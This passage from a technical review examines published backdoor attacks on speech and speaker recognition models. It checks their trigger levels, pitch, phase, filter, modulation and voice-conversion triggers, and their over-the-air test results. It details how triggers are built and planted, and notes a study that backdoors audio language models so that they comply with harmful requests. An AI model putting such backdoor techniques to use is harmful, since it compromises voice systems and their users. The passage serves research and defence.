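Zhang and colleagues define this level as 10 · log₁₀(Pₜ/Pₙ), where Pₜ is the power of the trigger and Pₙ is the power of the environmental noise. They average it over a short period, such as the first 0.2 seconds. They do not give the noise's source or absolute level, and their figures disagree. In the results tables, the triggers are between 10.6 and 30.1 dB below the noise for data poisoning and between 28.9 and 95.5 dB below it for training outsourcing. In the discussion, they are only 3.54 and 7.71 dB below it, and an earlier attack's trigger is listed as 88.75 dB above the noise. In 16-bit audio, that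 is possible only if the noise is about one quantization step or less, which is close to digital silence.

The rest of this analysis is also not in the paper. Suppose the noise in a recording is 60 dB below full scale, the largest value that 16-bit audio can hold. The noise then has an RMS amplitude of 33 steps. The triggers have the following sizes:

| Reported level relative to noise | Model, dataset and attacker | Attack success rate | RMS size of trigger in 16-bit steps |
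|---|---|---|---|
| −10.6 dB | Recurrent keyword network, Speech Commands, data poisoning | 99.92% | 9.7 |
| −30.1 dB | DeepSpeaker, VCTK, data poisoning | 99.82% | 1.0 |
| −58.7 dB | Convolutional keyword network, AudioMNIST, training outsourcing | 98.94% | 0.04 |
| −95.5 dB | DeepSpeaker, VCTK, training outsourcing | 99.94% | 0.0006 |

An ordinary 16-bit file can store the first two but not the last. To change a sample that is already a whole number of steps, the trigger must move it by at least half a step. Even if the trigger put all its energy for the whole second into one of the 48,000 samples, that sample would move by only about 0.12 steps, so saving the file would restore the original recording exactly. Louder noise would hardly help, because even if it filled the entire 16-bit range, a trigger 95.5 dB below it would have an RMS amplitude of only 0.55 steps.

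A program that keeps samples as floating-point numbers avoids the rounding, but the noise still hides the trigger. A detector matched to the exact trigger gains 47 dB against white noise by adding up the trigger's contribution over all 48,000 samples, but this still leaves the trigger 49 dB below the noise. A model that succeeds on 99.94% of inputs must therefore detect the trigger where the noise is missing or much weaker.

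Zero-padded clips could provide such a place. Many systems pad short recordings with zeros, so even a tiny trigger is the only signal in the padding. If samples lie between −1 and 1, the trigger has an expected energy of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ in each STFT cell of a 400-sample Hann frame, and its logarithm is −30.8. A front end with an energy floor of 10⁻¹⁰, as in the earlier examples, outputs −23.0 with or without the trigger. With a floor of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the rounding unit of double-precision arithmetic, the trigger raises the padded cells from −36.0 to −30.8, which a model could easily learn. Without a logarithm, the change would be negligible next to ordinary speech values. The paper does not state whether its spectrogram models take logarithms or what floor they use.

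This explanation fits the quietest case, VCTK, poorly, because VCTK consists of read sentences and one-second excerpts from them would rarely need padding. For data poisoning, Zhang and colleagues also cut the trigger to the length of each recording, which may keep it out of the padding. Padding is more plausible for the datasets of single words, and for attacks where the attacker trains the model, because the main objective there adds the trigger without cutting it.

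Alternatively, the trigger may get much louder after the first 0.2 seconds. The paper's bit-depth test gives this some support. Reducing the audio to 8 bits lowered success for the −58.7 dB trigger only from 98.94% to 98.07%. One 8-bit step equals 256 of the 16-bit steps, so at the level in the table, both the trigger and the background noise should have disappeared. Either the trigger was louder than reported in the part that mattered, or the test added it after reducing the bit depth.

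The room tests have the same problem. For the model and dataset used in these tests, the paper lists a trigger level of −72.5 dB when training is outsourced. With room noise of about 40 dB, that trigger would reach the microphone at roughly −32 dB, far below the threshold of hearing at 0 dB. The played trigger was presumably much louder, and a level 7.71 dB below the noise would be more plausible. The success rates may well be correct, but the extreme levels are poor evidence that a real sound so quiet can activate a backdoor.

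In both attack settings, models that take MFCCs generally needed louder triggers than models that take spectrograms, which keep fine stripes that MFCCs smooth away. Under training outsourcing, the triggers were 29 to 48 dB below the noise for MFCC models and 37 to 96 dB below it for spectrogram models.

### Raising the pitch in the STFT

Some attackers edit the STFT of the speech itself and convert the result to audio. *PBSM* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) raises the pitch of a spoken command by five semitones, finds its loudest part and adds a very short, loud signal next to it. The loud speech is meant to mask the added signal. An inverse STFT then produces the poisoned recording, and the victim's front end computes a log-mel spectrogram from it.

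Raising the pitch by five semitones multiplies every frequency by about 1.33, so a voice at 200 Hz rises to 267 Hz and its harmonics rise in proportion. The published pseudocode instead adds 5 to each frequency, which would change the ratios between the harmonics, so the text and the algorithm describe different sounds. The pseudocode also leaves the phases unchanged. With a hop of 10 ms, a 200 Hz tone completes two cycles between frames, while a 267 Hz tone completes 2.67. Unless the attacker corrects the phases, neighbouring frames fall out of phase and partly cancel each other. Pitch-shifting software normally makes this correction.

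The model never receives the edited array, so these flaws do not prevent the attack from working. Cai and colleagues report an average attack success rate close to 90% on three keyword networks, with less than 1% of the data poisoned and accuracy changed by less than one point. The short signal alone worked poorly on a network with a recurrent layer, which processes frames in order. The pitch change, which affected the whole recording, worked better on that network.

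Of 20 volunteers, 95% found the poisoned clips natural and none noticed the added signal. *GDBack* reports much lower speech quality for its own version of the trigger, which adds a 100 ms segment. UTMOS, an automatic predictor of speech quality, gave clean speech an average of 4.08 and triggered speech 1.29, and no triggered clip scored above 3. The attack succeeded on at least 99.84% of inputs in that comparison, which suggests the louder or longer signal made the trigger easier to learn as well as easier to hear.

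### Phase templates

Two other attacks, PhaseBack and StealthPhase, write fixed phases into the STFT and keep the speech magnitudes. *GDBack* describes both and compares them with its own trigger. PhaseBack sets the phase to a single value in five low-frequency bins (31 to 156 Hz with a 512-point transform). StealthPhase copies the phases of a reference recording into the highest 150 bins, from about 3.3 kHz upwards.

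Neither edit generally gives a consistent spectrogram. With a hop of 160 samples (10 ms at 16 kHz), for example, a steady tone has the same phase at the start of every frame only if its frequency is a multiple of 100 Hz. A 125 Hz tone advances by 1.25 cycles per hop. If an attacker gives the 125 Hz bin the same phase in every frame, each frame contains a wave a quarter of a cycle out of step with the last, and the inverse STFT averages these mismatched waves. The rebuilt audio has neither the exact phases in the template nor the exact magnitudes of the original speech.

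Those altered magnitudes are side-effect features, and they may be what activates the backdoor in a model that discards phase, because such a model could not respond to an edit that changed only the phase.

### A filter applied to the samples

*GDBack* uses its all-pass filter instead of the template. The attacker runs each recording through ten identical copies of the filter, but the phases still differ from one poisoned recording to another.

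Filtering samples always gives a consistent spectrogram, because the filter's output is a waveform. A phase template instead specifies an array that the inverse STFT must alter. Consistency only means that a waveform with that spectrogram exists. A filter can still raise a recording's peaks above full scale, because an all-pass filter preserves energy but not peak height.

Multiplying each STFT cell by the filter's response would not be equivalent to filtering the waveform. A delay would push the end of the sound out of its frame, and the Fourier transform would wrap it around to the beginning. Longer delays would make this error worse.

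The main experiments used 251 speakers from each of two datasets, with 5% of the training recordings poisoned. ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector take spectral features as input, while RawNet3 takes the waveform. The attack success rates in the table exclude recordings of the target speaker.

| Dataset and model | PhaseBack | StealthPhase | GDBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, ECAPA-TDNN | 99.12% | 73.87% | 99.70% |
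| LibriSpeech, x-vector | 96.75% | 87.71% | 98.71% |
| LibriSpeech, RawNet3 | 91.33% | 77.32% | 94.89% |
| VoxCeleb1, ECAPA-TDNN | 95.13% | 59.42% | 94.66% |
| VoxCeleb1, x-vector | 95.83% | 62.49% | 97.82% |
| VoxCeleb1, RawNet3 | 65.34% | 95.73% | 96.24% |
| Mean | 90.58% | 76.09% | 97.00% |

Accuracy on clean recordings stayed within 1.54 points of that of the unpoisoned models. The filter changed the speech very little. The filtered speech had a UTMOS score of 4.03, and Whisper's word error rate rose from 6.48% to 6.73%.

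The attack succeeds on ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector because its delays are long enough to appear in spectral features, which hide short delays. For a filter with pole radius r, each copy delays its centre frequency by about (1 + r)/(1 − r) samples. The paper uses r = 0.9 and a centre frequency of 4 kHz, which gives 19 samples per copy and about 190 samples, or 11.9 ms, for all ten copies. Frequencies near 4 kHz therefore arrive more than one 10 ms hop late, which is clearly visible in a magnitude spectrogram.

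The paper's own tests fit this account. The researchers kept one backdoored ECAPA-TDNN fixed and varied the filter on test recordings. Converting their settings to delays puts the results in a single order:

| Filter at test time | Delay at 4 kHz | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5, ten copies | 2.1 ms | 0.0% |
| r = 0.9, two copies | 2.4 ms | 0.6% |
| r = 0.7, ten copies | 3.7 ms | 1.9% |
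| r = 0.9, four copies | 4.8 ms | 16.6% |
| r = 0.8, ten copies | 5.7 ms | 39.2% |
| r = 0.9, six copies | 7.1 ms | 67.9% |
| r = 0.85, ten copies | 7.8 ms | 85.3% |
| r = 0.9, eight copies | 9.5 ms | 94.4% |
| r = 0.9, ten copies (as trained) | 11.9 ms | 98.7% |

Moving the centre frequency by 500 Hz in either direction reduced success to 1.5% or less, so the model had learned a delay at a particular frequency. Attackers who trained a new model for each centre frequency still succeeded over a broad range.

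Another test separated the signal's phase from its magnitude. The model identified the target speaker 99.80% of the time when the triggered phase was kept, but only 0.30% of the time when only the magnitude was kept, about the same as for clean speech. *GDBack* attributes the backdoor to phase. A model that takes spectral magnitudes as input could still respond to such a trigger if the test used the phase of the whole recording, because that phase encodes when each frequency arrives, and splitting the recording into short frames turns arrival times into magnitudes.

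Some of the high scores under heavy distortion may not come from the trigger. Low-pass filtering at 3.4 kHz removes the frequencies with the longest delays, and the delay at 3.4 kHz is only about 2 ms. ECAPA-TDNN still labeled 98.92% of triggered recordings as the target speaker, but its accuracy on clean recordings fell to 13.59%. The model may label most low-passed speech as the target speaker, with or without the trigger, but the paper does not report how often that happens. RawNet3 kept 94.13% clean accuracy under the same filter and still labeled 98.21% of triggered recordings as the target speaker, probably because it can detect the remaining phase changes in the waveform.

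The same doubt applies to the results with strong noise and simulated echo. With music only 5 dB quieter than the speech, attack success was 97.0% and clean accuracy was 28.7%. With a reverberation time of 0.8 seconds, attack success was 82.0% and clean accuracy was 40.2%.

For the over-the-air test, a smartphone played 200 triggered recordings to a computer 1 metre away. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 96.5% on ECAPA-TDNN and from 96.0% to 78.0% on RawNet3, and rose from 98.5% to 99.0% on x-vector. The trigger was already in the recordings, and a person in the room cannot apply this filter while talking.

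Standard defences did little against the backdoor. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that sends every input to one label, gave the target label an anomaly score of 1.71, below its detection threshold of 2. Fifty epochs of further training on clean recordings left the backdoor nearly intact.

### Modulation

Modulation also acts on the samples. Cai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Modulation-Based Backdoors*, a 2026 conference paper on speaker recognition, multiply the waveform by a slowly varying gain:

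A(t) = a_center + a_range · sin(2πnt/T)

Here T is the length of the recording and n is the number of cycles. *GDBack*'s version of this trigger uses three cycles of gain between 0.3 and 2.0, a range of 16.5 dB. In log-mel features, this adds the same value, between −2.4 and +1.4, to all 40 bands of a frame, and it changes the lowest MFCC by −15.2 to +8.8. Subtracting the recording's mean does not remove the trigger, because the gain changes over time. A gain of 2.0 clips any sample above half of full scale.

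The second trigger is supposed to vary the frequency of the speech. The attacker builds a sine wave whose rate moves between 1 and 4 Hz and applies it through an undefined "modulation operator". The paper describes this operation as changing the frequency in one passage and as multiplication in time in another. Multiplying speech by such a wave would make it fade in and out without changing its pitch. Either version returns audio samples, so both triggers are consistent, but another researcher could not be sure of reproducing the second one from the description.

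Across eight model-dataset pairs with 5% poisoning, amplitude modulation succeeded on 94.76–97.98% of inputs and frequency modulation on 97.05–99.23%. Results for the same trigger vary much more between papers. On LibriSpeech with RawNet3, amplitude modulation scored 96.62% in the original paper and 61.27% in *GDBack*. On the same dataset with ECAPA-TDNN, also with 5% poisoning, PhaseBack scored 65.76% in *Modulation-Based Backdoors* and 99.12% in *GDBack*. Different settings or speakers may explain some of the gap, but a trigger's score as a baseline in another paper is weak evidence of its strength.

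### Changing the voice

Voice conversion keeps the words of a recording and replaces the speaker's voice, usually by editing learned features and then running a vocoder. *Pmeta-TLA* uses VSVC, an attack whose trigger is a converted voice, as a baseline. It reports that VSVC succeeded on 97.27–99.27% of test inputs across four keyword networks, with 300 to 400 poisoned clips.

*Pmeta-TLA* changes the voice in only part of each recording:

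1. A speech encoder trained without transcripts turns the recording into a sequence of vectors.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the vectors by similarity, and the attacker selects one group.
3. For each vector in that group, the attacker finds the nearest vectors in recordings of the trigger voice, averages them and substitutes the average.
4. A vocoder turns the edited sequence into speech.

Encoding the finished audio would probably give vectors somewhat different from the substituted ones, because an average of several real vectors may not be something the encoder would output for any sound, and the substituted vectors have neighbours from another speaker. The attack does not depend on recovering the substituted vectors, because the victim is a separate keyword network that computes its own features from the audio. The poisoned clips and the test clips both pass through the vocoder, so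 the network learns whatever the vocoder produces.

With a single trigger voice and 350 to 450 poisoned clips, this attack succeeded on 97.47–99.13% of inputs, about the same rate as when the whole recording was converted. The position of the altered segment made no significant difference. On the two networks tested, the success rate was at least 96.20% after filtering out high frequencies, filtering out low frequencies, or adding babble noise, and at least 94.93% after all three together.

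The comparison omits recordings that went through the encoder and vocoder without a change of voice. Vocoders can leave small artefacts, and if only poisoned clips pass through one, the network could learn the artefacts instead of the voice. An attacker who plays converted audio might succeed either way, but a person who naturally has the trigger voice would activate the backdoor only if the network had learned the voice.

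## Recordings in real rooms compared with digital scores

In a real room, a loudspeaker or a voice produces the trigger and a microphone picks it up. Digital tests skip these steps, and most attacks score lower when researchers include them. The loss ranges from almost nothing to more than half of the digital score, depending on the trigger, the model and how loudly the attacker can play the sound.

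### What playback does to a trigger

Chen and colleagues model the received sound as h ∗ T(x) + n, where the impulse response h is roughly what the microphone would record if someone made a very short click at the loudspeaker's position. It consists of the direct sound, then separate early reflections, then a dense tail of late reverberation. Convolution replaces each sample of the played audio with a scaled copy of this response and adds the copies together.

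When the attacker mixes a trigger δ into speech x and plays the mixture, the microphone receives h ∗ x + h ∗ δ + n. When a person speaks and a loudspeaker elsewhere plays the trigger, each sound has its own impulse response, and the microphone receives h₁ ∗ x + h₂ ∗ δ + n. In both cases, the room's contribution to the side-effect features η changes whenever a sound source or the microphone moves.

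The length of the tail determines how far a trigger spreads in time. The usual measure is RT60, the time that sound takes to fade by 60 dB. Chen and colleagues estimate it with Eyring's formula:

RT60 = 24 · ln(10) · V / (−c · S · ln(1 − α))

V is the room's volume, S its surface area, c the speed of sound (343 m/s) and α the average share of sound energy that the surfaces absorb. Their first test room measured 6.0 × 5.5 × 2.6 m. If its surfaces absorbed 20% of the energy, a value chosen here for illustration, its RT60 would be 0.49 seconds.

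Reverberation in such a room fades by about 1.2 dB per 10 ms frame. A click that touches only three frames of a clean file leaves echoes in the room that take about 160 ms, or 16 frames, to fade by 20 dB, so it becomes a streak wherever the echoes are strong. Silencing 25 ms of audio empties one frame of a file, but in the room, echoes of the preceding sound fill the gap and have faded by only 3 dB when it ends.

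The recorded level of a steady tone in a room depends on the microphone's position. A 1 kHz tone has a wavelength of 34 cm, so a reflection that travels 17 cm further than the direct sound arrives half a cycle late and partly cancels it. Moving the microphone by the width of a hand can therefore make the same trigger much louder or quieter.

Distance also changes how loud the trigger is relative to the speech. Direct sound loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so if a user speaks 0.3 m from a phone and the attacker's loudspeaker is 1.5 m away, the trigger loses 14 dB more than the speech on the way to the microphone. Microphones also limit which triggers can be recorded. One of the three that Chen and colleagues tested covers only 100 Hz to 16 kHz, which excludes an ultrasonic trigger before any software processes the recording.

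### Additive triggers played aloud

Koffas and colleagues reached nearly 100% attack success in their strongest digital setup, which used a one-second 21 kHz tone and 80 poisoned recordings. To test the attack on a phone, they put a model backdoored this way into an Android app on a Huawei P9 Lite and played the tone from a laptop or home-cinema speakers at distances of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, with 15 runs for each setting.

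The tone activated the backdoor only in silence. When someone spoke one of the nine other commands, the tone was too weak to override the speech, although it worked better when the person spoke quietly or was further from the phone. In silence, the laptop worked well only right next to the phone, while the home-cinema speakers exceeded 80% at up to 1 m. If each run counts as one attempt, a rate above 80% means at least 13 successes out of 15, for which the 95% confidence interval is roughly 62% to 96%. Koffas and colleagues say the test succeeded from both devices within 1.5 m, which is more favourable than these results.

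Activation in silence is still a threat because it makes the phone act on a command that nobody gave. But the digital score measures how often the trigger overrides a spoken word, and the phone test gives little evidence that it does this on a phone.

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed the *FlowMur* trigger for playback. They have no access to the victim's model, so they train a substitute and use it to optimise a sound half as long as the recording. While optimising the sound, they place it at random positions and add background noise from a set of 100 clips. They also add noise to the poisoned training recordings.

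On digital files, the attack succeeded on 99.83% of English commands and 98.29% of Persian football keywords. With a loudspeaker or a person 1 m from the microphone, it succeeded more than 80% of the time in a quiet setting and more than 60% in a noisy one. The gap could be as large as 20 points in quiet and 40 in noise, even though the attack prepares for noise. It doesn't prepare for echoes, so it covers n in the room model but not h. Zhang and colleagues found that simulating echoes made a large difference on live speech.

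In digital files, the *FlowMur* trigger has 30 dB less energy than the speech. If a voice reaches the microphone at 60 dB, a trigger at the same ratio arrives at about 30 dB, which is quieter than the background noise in most offices. An attacker can play the trigger louder, but people nearby can then hear it more easily. An inaudibility score measured on files and a success rate measured in a room may therefore describe the trigger at different volumes.

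An earlier attack by Shi and colleagues (2022) takes echoes into account. It optimises the trigger and the model together, inserts the trigger at random positions and includes distortion from the sound channel while optimising. Krčo and colleagues describe the resulting triggers as sounds shorter than a second that imitate birdsong or footsteps. The attacker must control the victim's training process.

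Chen and colleagues rebuilt this attack and three others and tested all four under the same conditions. They played recordings through a loudspeaker 1.5 m from a microphone in five rooms with different dimensions and wall materials. They attacked three networks that recognise spoken commands and three that identify who is speaking.

When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the attack by Shi and colleagues and played its trigger in real rooms, it succeeded between 35% and 98% of the time, depending on the network. They describe the gap between these results and its digital performance as large. The rooms and the kind of trigger were the same for every network, so a recorded score from one network is a poor guide to how the attack would do on others. Chen and colleagues were comparing this and other attacks with their own, so they had less reason to tune them. Their version of the Shi attack used a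 200 ms trigger limited to 2% of full scale, and a louder or longer one might have done better.

The other three triggers were a half-second tone at 1 kHz, a quarter-second tone at 21 kHz and a 200 ms burst of background noise. The attack success rate fell clearly for both tones. The drop for the 21 kHz tone is weak evidence about the effect of rooms, because most of these systems discard frequencies that high anyway. The noise burst kept a satisfactory success rate but substantially reduced accuracy on clean speech for two of the six networks, which would make the backdoor easier to notice.

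### A siren beside the speech

Yun and colleagues tested their siren on a transcriber built on the backdoored HuBERT encoder. They used 204 randomly selected recordings, an iPad Pro loudspeaker and a MacBook Pro microphone 1 m away. In one test, a single loudspeaker played speech already mixed with the siren. In another, two loudspeakers on opposite sides of the microphone played the speech and the siren separately.

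The attack is meant to ruin the transcript, not to produce a chosen label, so its effect is measured by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Every test was also run on a clean model to show how much of the damage comes from the backdoor.

| Input | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, digital | 11.22% | 11.46% | 0.24 |
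| Speech, recorded | 15.30% | 16.56% | 1.26 |
| Speech with siren, digital | 13.77% | 99.88% | 86.11 |
| Speech with siren, recorded, one loudspeaker | 25.11% | 80.71% | 55.60 |
| Speech with siren, recorded, two loudspeakers | 24.84% | 82.74% | 57.90 |

Yun and colleagues conclude that playing the trigger in a room makes the model get at least 80% of words wrong. About 25 points of this error would occur without a backdoor, because the clean model also makes errors when a siren plays in a room. The backdoor itself adds about 86 points of error on digital files and 56 to 58 in the room, so its effect in the room is roughly two-thirds as large.

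The results can also be compared by the share of the possible increase in error that the backdoor causes. If the clean model's error rate is already 25%, a backdoor can add only about 75 points. The backdoor causes 74–77% of the possible increase in the room and 99.9% on files. Playback weakens the attack on either calculation, though the loss looks smaller on this one. With 204 recordings, the two-point difference between the recorded tests is too small to mean much.

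The siren was probably louder relative to the speech in the room than in the digital experiments, where the speech was 10 dB stronger than the trigger. For the recordings, the team adjusted the two to a similar perceived loudness. The siren raised the clean model's error rate by 2.6 points on files and by nearly 10 in the room, so the recorded siren meets Yun and colleagues' requirement that a trigger have little effect on a clean model less well. At the original ratio, the siren would have harmed the clean model less, but it might also have activated the backdoor less reliably.

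The attack needed no simulated echoes during training. A one-second siren covers about 100 frames and contains little fine detail for echoes to blur, which may explain why so much of the effect remained. Yun and colleagues tested only the siren over the air, and only on transcription. They tested their other triggers (a bark, a flute and an oboe) and their eight other tasks only digitally.

Real sirens and barking dogs can also activate such a backdoor by accident. To avoid this, Yun and colleagues trained another model to respond only to a beep followed by a bark. In digital files, this sequence raised the word error rate to 81.9%, compared with 14.9% for the bark alone, 11.9% for the beep alone and 12.5% for the two in reverse order. In a reverberant room, the tail of the beep would overlap the bark, and they did not record this trigger in such a room.

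### Triggers that nobody has to insert

Some attacks use a sound already present in the environment as the trigger. Lan and colleagues describe an attack that selects the background noise most likely to occur near the target system. The attacker doesn't need a loudspeaker but may have to wait a long time for the noise to occur.

Chen and colleagues use the room's echoes as the trigger, so the model learns the same distortion that weakens other triggers. In their full attack, TrojanRoom, the attacker estimates the room's size and materials and the positions of the device and speaker, without measuring the room's echoes. A generative network trained on real impulse responses then produces plausible echoes from these estimates. Everyone who talks in the room produces these echoes, so the attacker poisons only one class of speech, such as a particular word outside the system's vocabulary. Other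 speech should not activate the backdoor.

In the five-room test, the attack's success rate averaged between 92.85% and 98.52% for the command networks and between 97.41% and 100% for the speaker networks. Accuracy on other speech fell by less than 3 points. The test in each room used 200 commands and 1,000 speaker utterances for the smaller tasks, and 700 commands and 2,500 utterances for the larger ones. By default, the attacker poisons 10% of the training data. The attack worked well only when at least 5–6% was poisoned, far more than the other attacks described above need on files.

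In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues measured the impulse responses of ten rooms, including the original five, and applied them to speech digitally. When training and testing used the same room, the attack on the command network BC-ResNet succeeded on 89.0–96.3% of inputs in the original five rooms, with an average of 92.7%, compared with 92.85% on the actual recordings. The attack on the speaker network ECAPA-TDNN succeeded on 100% of inputs in both cases. Playback barely changed the attack's success rate because the model had learned the effect of playback.

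The attack depends heavily on the room. When Chen and colleagues trained BC-ResNet on one room's echoes and tested it with another's, the attack succeeded 2.2% to 42.5% of the time if the rooms were dissimilar and 36.7% to 68.8% of the time if they were similar in size and materials. Rearranging the furniture in the original room also greatly reduced success, but adding a few chairs made little difference. Across 41 loudspeaker positions in one room, success with spoken commands ranged from 63.4% to 97.8% and was lower close to the microphone, where echoes are weaker.

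Live speech was less reliable than playback. Five volunteers, none of them in the training data, each spoke 200 commands and 50 longer sentences 1.5 m from the microphone. Success ranged from 43.39% to 95.05% for commands and from 85.71% to 100% for speaker recognition. The lowest rate for commands was about 50 points below the lowest rate for playback, but a device would still be at risk if an attacker needed only one successful attempt.

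Krčo and colleagues use a person's own voice as the trigger. They tested their backdoors on stored clips, but these were real recordings of the target speakers, made on different occasions from the training clips. The trigger had therefore already passed through ordinary rooms and microphones.

The 90.2% reported for Whisper-medium is the average for the actress Judi Dench over three training runs. For four other speakers, the averages were between 49.9% and 67.7%. Similar voices could also activate the backdoor in a model that targeted the actress Naomi Watts, which responded to 10.9% of the clips from the 16 speakers closest to her in voice.

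To see what worse conditions would do, Krčo and colleagues distorted the Judi Dench clips by computer.

| Distortion | Mean attack success rate | Standard deviation over three training runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 14.3 points |
| Noise 10 dB below the speech | 81.4% | 27.7 points |
| Reverberation with an RT60 of 0.3 seconds | 83.5% | 25.4 points |
| Telephone band, 300–3,400 Hz | 53.2% | 49.0 points |

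The averages suggest that the backdoor tolerates noise and mild echo, but results vary widely between models. Over the telephone, the three models had a mean score of 53.2% and a standard deviation of 49.0 points, which is possible only if one scored below about 3% and another above about 96%. Two attackers could therefore follow the same procedure and get one backdoor that works over the telephone and one that almost never does. By the same calculation, the weakest model scored about 50% with noise, compared with about 74% on undistorted clips.

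### Digital and recorded results side by side

The table compares attacks that have both digital and real-room results. The percentages are attack success rates, except those for Yun and colleagues, which are word error rates.

| Attack and trigger | Recorded test | Digital result | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koffas and colleagues, 21 kHz tone | Laptop or home-cinema speakers to an Android phone, 0–1.5 m, 15 runs per setting | Close to 100% | In silence, above 80% up to 1 m from the home-cinema speakers, and high only at 0 m from the laptop |
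| Lan and colleagues, optimised sound | Loudspeaker or person 1 m from a microphone | 98.29–99.83% | Above 80% in quiet, above 60% in noise |
| Yun and colleagues, siren | iPad Pro loudspeakers to a MacBook Pro microphone, 1 m, 204 recordings | 99.88% (clean model 13.77%) | 80.71–82.74% (clean model 24.84–25.11%) |
| Chen and colleagues, room echoes, BC-ResNet | Loudspeaker to a Rode microphone, 1.5 m, five rooms, 200 commands in each | 92.7% with echoes applied by computer | 92.85% |
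| Chen and colleagues, room echoes, ECAPA-TDNN | Same equipment and rooms, 1,000 utterances in each | 100% with echoes applied by computer | 100% |

The recorded scores for Zhang and colleagues (35.0–93.0%) and *GDBack* (78.0–99.0%) also vary widely. The table can't be used to rank the attacks, because the models, tasks and volumes differ. But among attacks with digital scores near 100%, results in real rooms range from failure whenever someone speaks to almost no loss.

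Most of these tests took place in a handful of rooms at distances of 1 to 2 m. Chen and colleagues' study, which used 41 positions and rearranged the furniture, shows how much a single room can vary, but few other studies have made such checks. A result from one position in one room may be far from the average an attacker would get.

The tests also rely heavily on recorded speech played through a loudspeaker. A recording contains the echoes of the place where it was made and picks up the echoes of the test room when played. Live speech has only the test room's echoes, and the person speaking varies in loudness and turns their head. Attack success was lower with live speech in the tests by Zhang and colleagues and, on commands, in those by Chen and colleagues. Even the two-loudspeaker test by Yun and colleagues, which matches their attack scenario most closely, uses a recording instead of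 a person.

None of the over-the-air tests used a model trained on patterns stamped directly into its features. Chen and colleagues discuss TrojanNet but did not rebuild it. Every model in the table learned its trigger from audio, so the gap between the digital and recorded results measures how playback changes a sound. It does not measure what a feature stamp would lose when converted to sound.

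## How the insertion point changes the threat a paper reports

An attack success rate of 99% can mean that a stranger with a loudspeaker could make a voice assistant obey a false command, or only that a researcher who edits the model's input array can change its answer. To tell these apart, a reader needs to know where the attacker inserted the trigger during training and during use, and what the attacker had to control each time.

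### Eleven attacks compared

Three more papers belong in such a comparison. *Speed Master* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues) changes the speed of a recording so that a speaker-recognition system accepts a stranger as an enrolled user. *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) brings together the pitch trigger of *PBSM* and the converted-voice trigger of VSVC. *Hidden in the Noise* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attacks audio language models that normally refuse harmful requests. The backdoored models comply when the request comes with a trigger such as background noise or an altered speaking rate.

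| Attack | Where the trigger enters in training | Where it enters in use | Features computed from triggered audio? | Form of the test audio | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, binary patch | Not in the data; a separate module learns the patches | Spectrogram | No | None | The model before release, then the feature array |
| Dahme, white patch | Spectrogram | Spectrogram | No | None | Training features and labels, then the feature array |
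| Liu and colleagues, noise | Audio | Audio | Yes | Files | The finished model, then the input file |
| Zhang and colleagues, frequency pattern | Audio | Audio | Yes | Files and room recordings | Training data or the whole training process, then a file or loudspeaker |
| Cai and colleagues, pitch or voice | Audio | Audio | Yes | Files and a physical setting | Training data, then the whole recording |
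| Ye and colleagues, speed | Audio | Audio | Yes | Files and room recordings | 0.6–2% of the training data, then the whole recording |
| *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, clicks | Audio | Audio | Yes | Files | 0.85–16.63% of the training segments, then the input file |
| Lin and colleagues, speed, noise and others | Audio | Audio | Yes | Files | Some training data or the model's weights, then the recording |
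| Yun and colleagues, siren | Audio | Audio | Yes | Files and room recordings | A published encoder, then a loudspeaker near the user |
| Chen and colleagues, room echoes | Audio | The room itself | Yes | Files and room recordings | Training data, then speech in the target room |
| Krčo and colleagues, a person's voice | Audio | The person's own speech | Yes | Recordings from separate sessions | The fine-tuning process, then nothing |

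Only Tang and colleagues and Dahme write the trigger into the features while the model is in use, though the pixel-pattern baseline in *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* may do so too. Tang and colleagues give no success rate for speech, and Dahme's patch made no difference to his model's answers, so neither reports a speech success rate clearly caused by a backdoor. Feature stamping has therefore inflated few published speech results so far. A more common gap is between adding a trigger to an audio file and playing it in a room.

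The last column matters as much as the insertion point. Changing the pitch or speed of speech affects every word, so the attacker must be the speaker or supply a complete recording, whereas a siren can play over someone else's speech.

Reviews of audio attacks tend to sort them by criteria other than insertion point. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting audio backdoors, separates attackers who only poison data from those who control training. The survey by Li and colleagues uses a similar scale of control. Network security has a clearer distinction by insertion point. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) sorts attacks on network traffic into feature-space and problem-space attacks, in the sense introduced earlier, but it covers evasion attacks and excludes papers that deal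 only with backdoors.

### Scores from a point the attacker cannot reach

Whether a volume change works as a trigger probably depends on where it is inserted. Lin and colleagues changed the volume of the audio and found that their models barely responded. The reason may be that, as Wang and colleagues observe, audio models routinely normalise each recording, which cancels any change in gain.

An attacker could instead add a volume increase to the log-mel values after the front end has subtracted each row's mean. The model then receives the whole change, but no recording can produce the resulting array. A study that added the gain at this point could report high success for a trigger that fails when the recording itself is made louder. elShehaby and Matrawy describe the same difficulty for network traffic, where a change such as a longer packet has to remain harmful after both feature extraction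 and the preprocessing that follows.

This inflation is an inference, since no study in the table tests the same trigger on the same model at both insertion points. Studies have measured the drop in success from digital files to sound played in a room, but an abstract can obscure it. The abstract of *Speed Master* reports a success rate above 99% with a poisoning rate of 0.6%. Those figures come from digital tests of the mode that changes pitch along with speed, and they hold in three of its four pairings of model and dataset. For the mode that preserves pitch, Ye and colleagues poisoned 2% of the data.

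The room test used only the pitch-preserving mode. The researchers added simulated echoes and noise during training, then played 100 clips in a conference room. The attack succeeded on 90% of the clips with both models (95% confidence interval about 83% to 94%).

### Stealth judged by eye

Dahme called his patch inaudible without converting it to sound. The image can be badly misleading here. A one-second clip with 98 frames and 128 mel bands has 12,544 cells, and a 12 × 12 patch changes 144 of them, or 1.1%. If the patch raises those cells by 20 dB, which is 4.6 in natural logarithms, the mean absolute change over the whole image is only 0.053.

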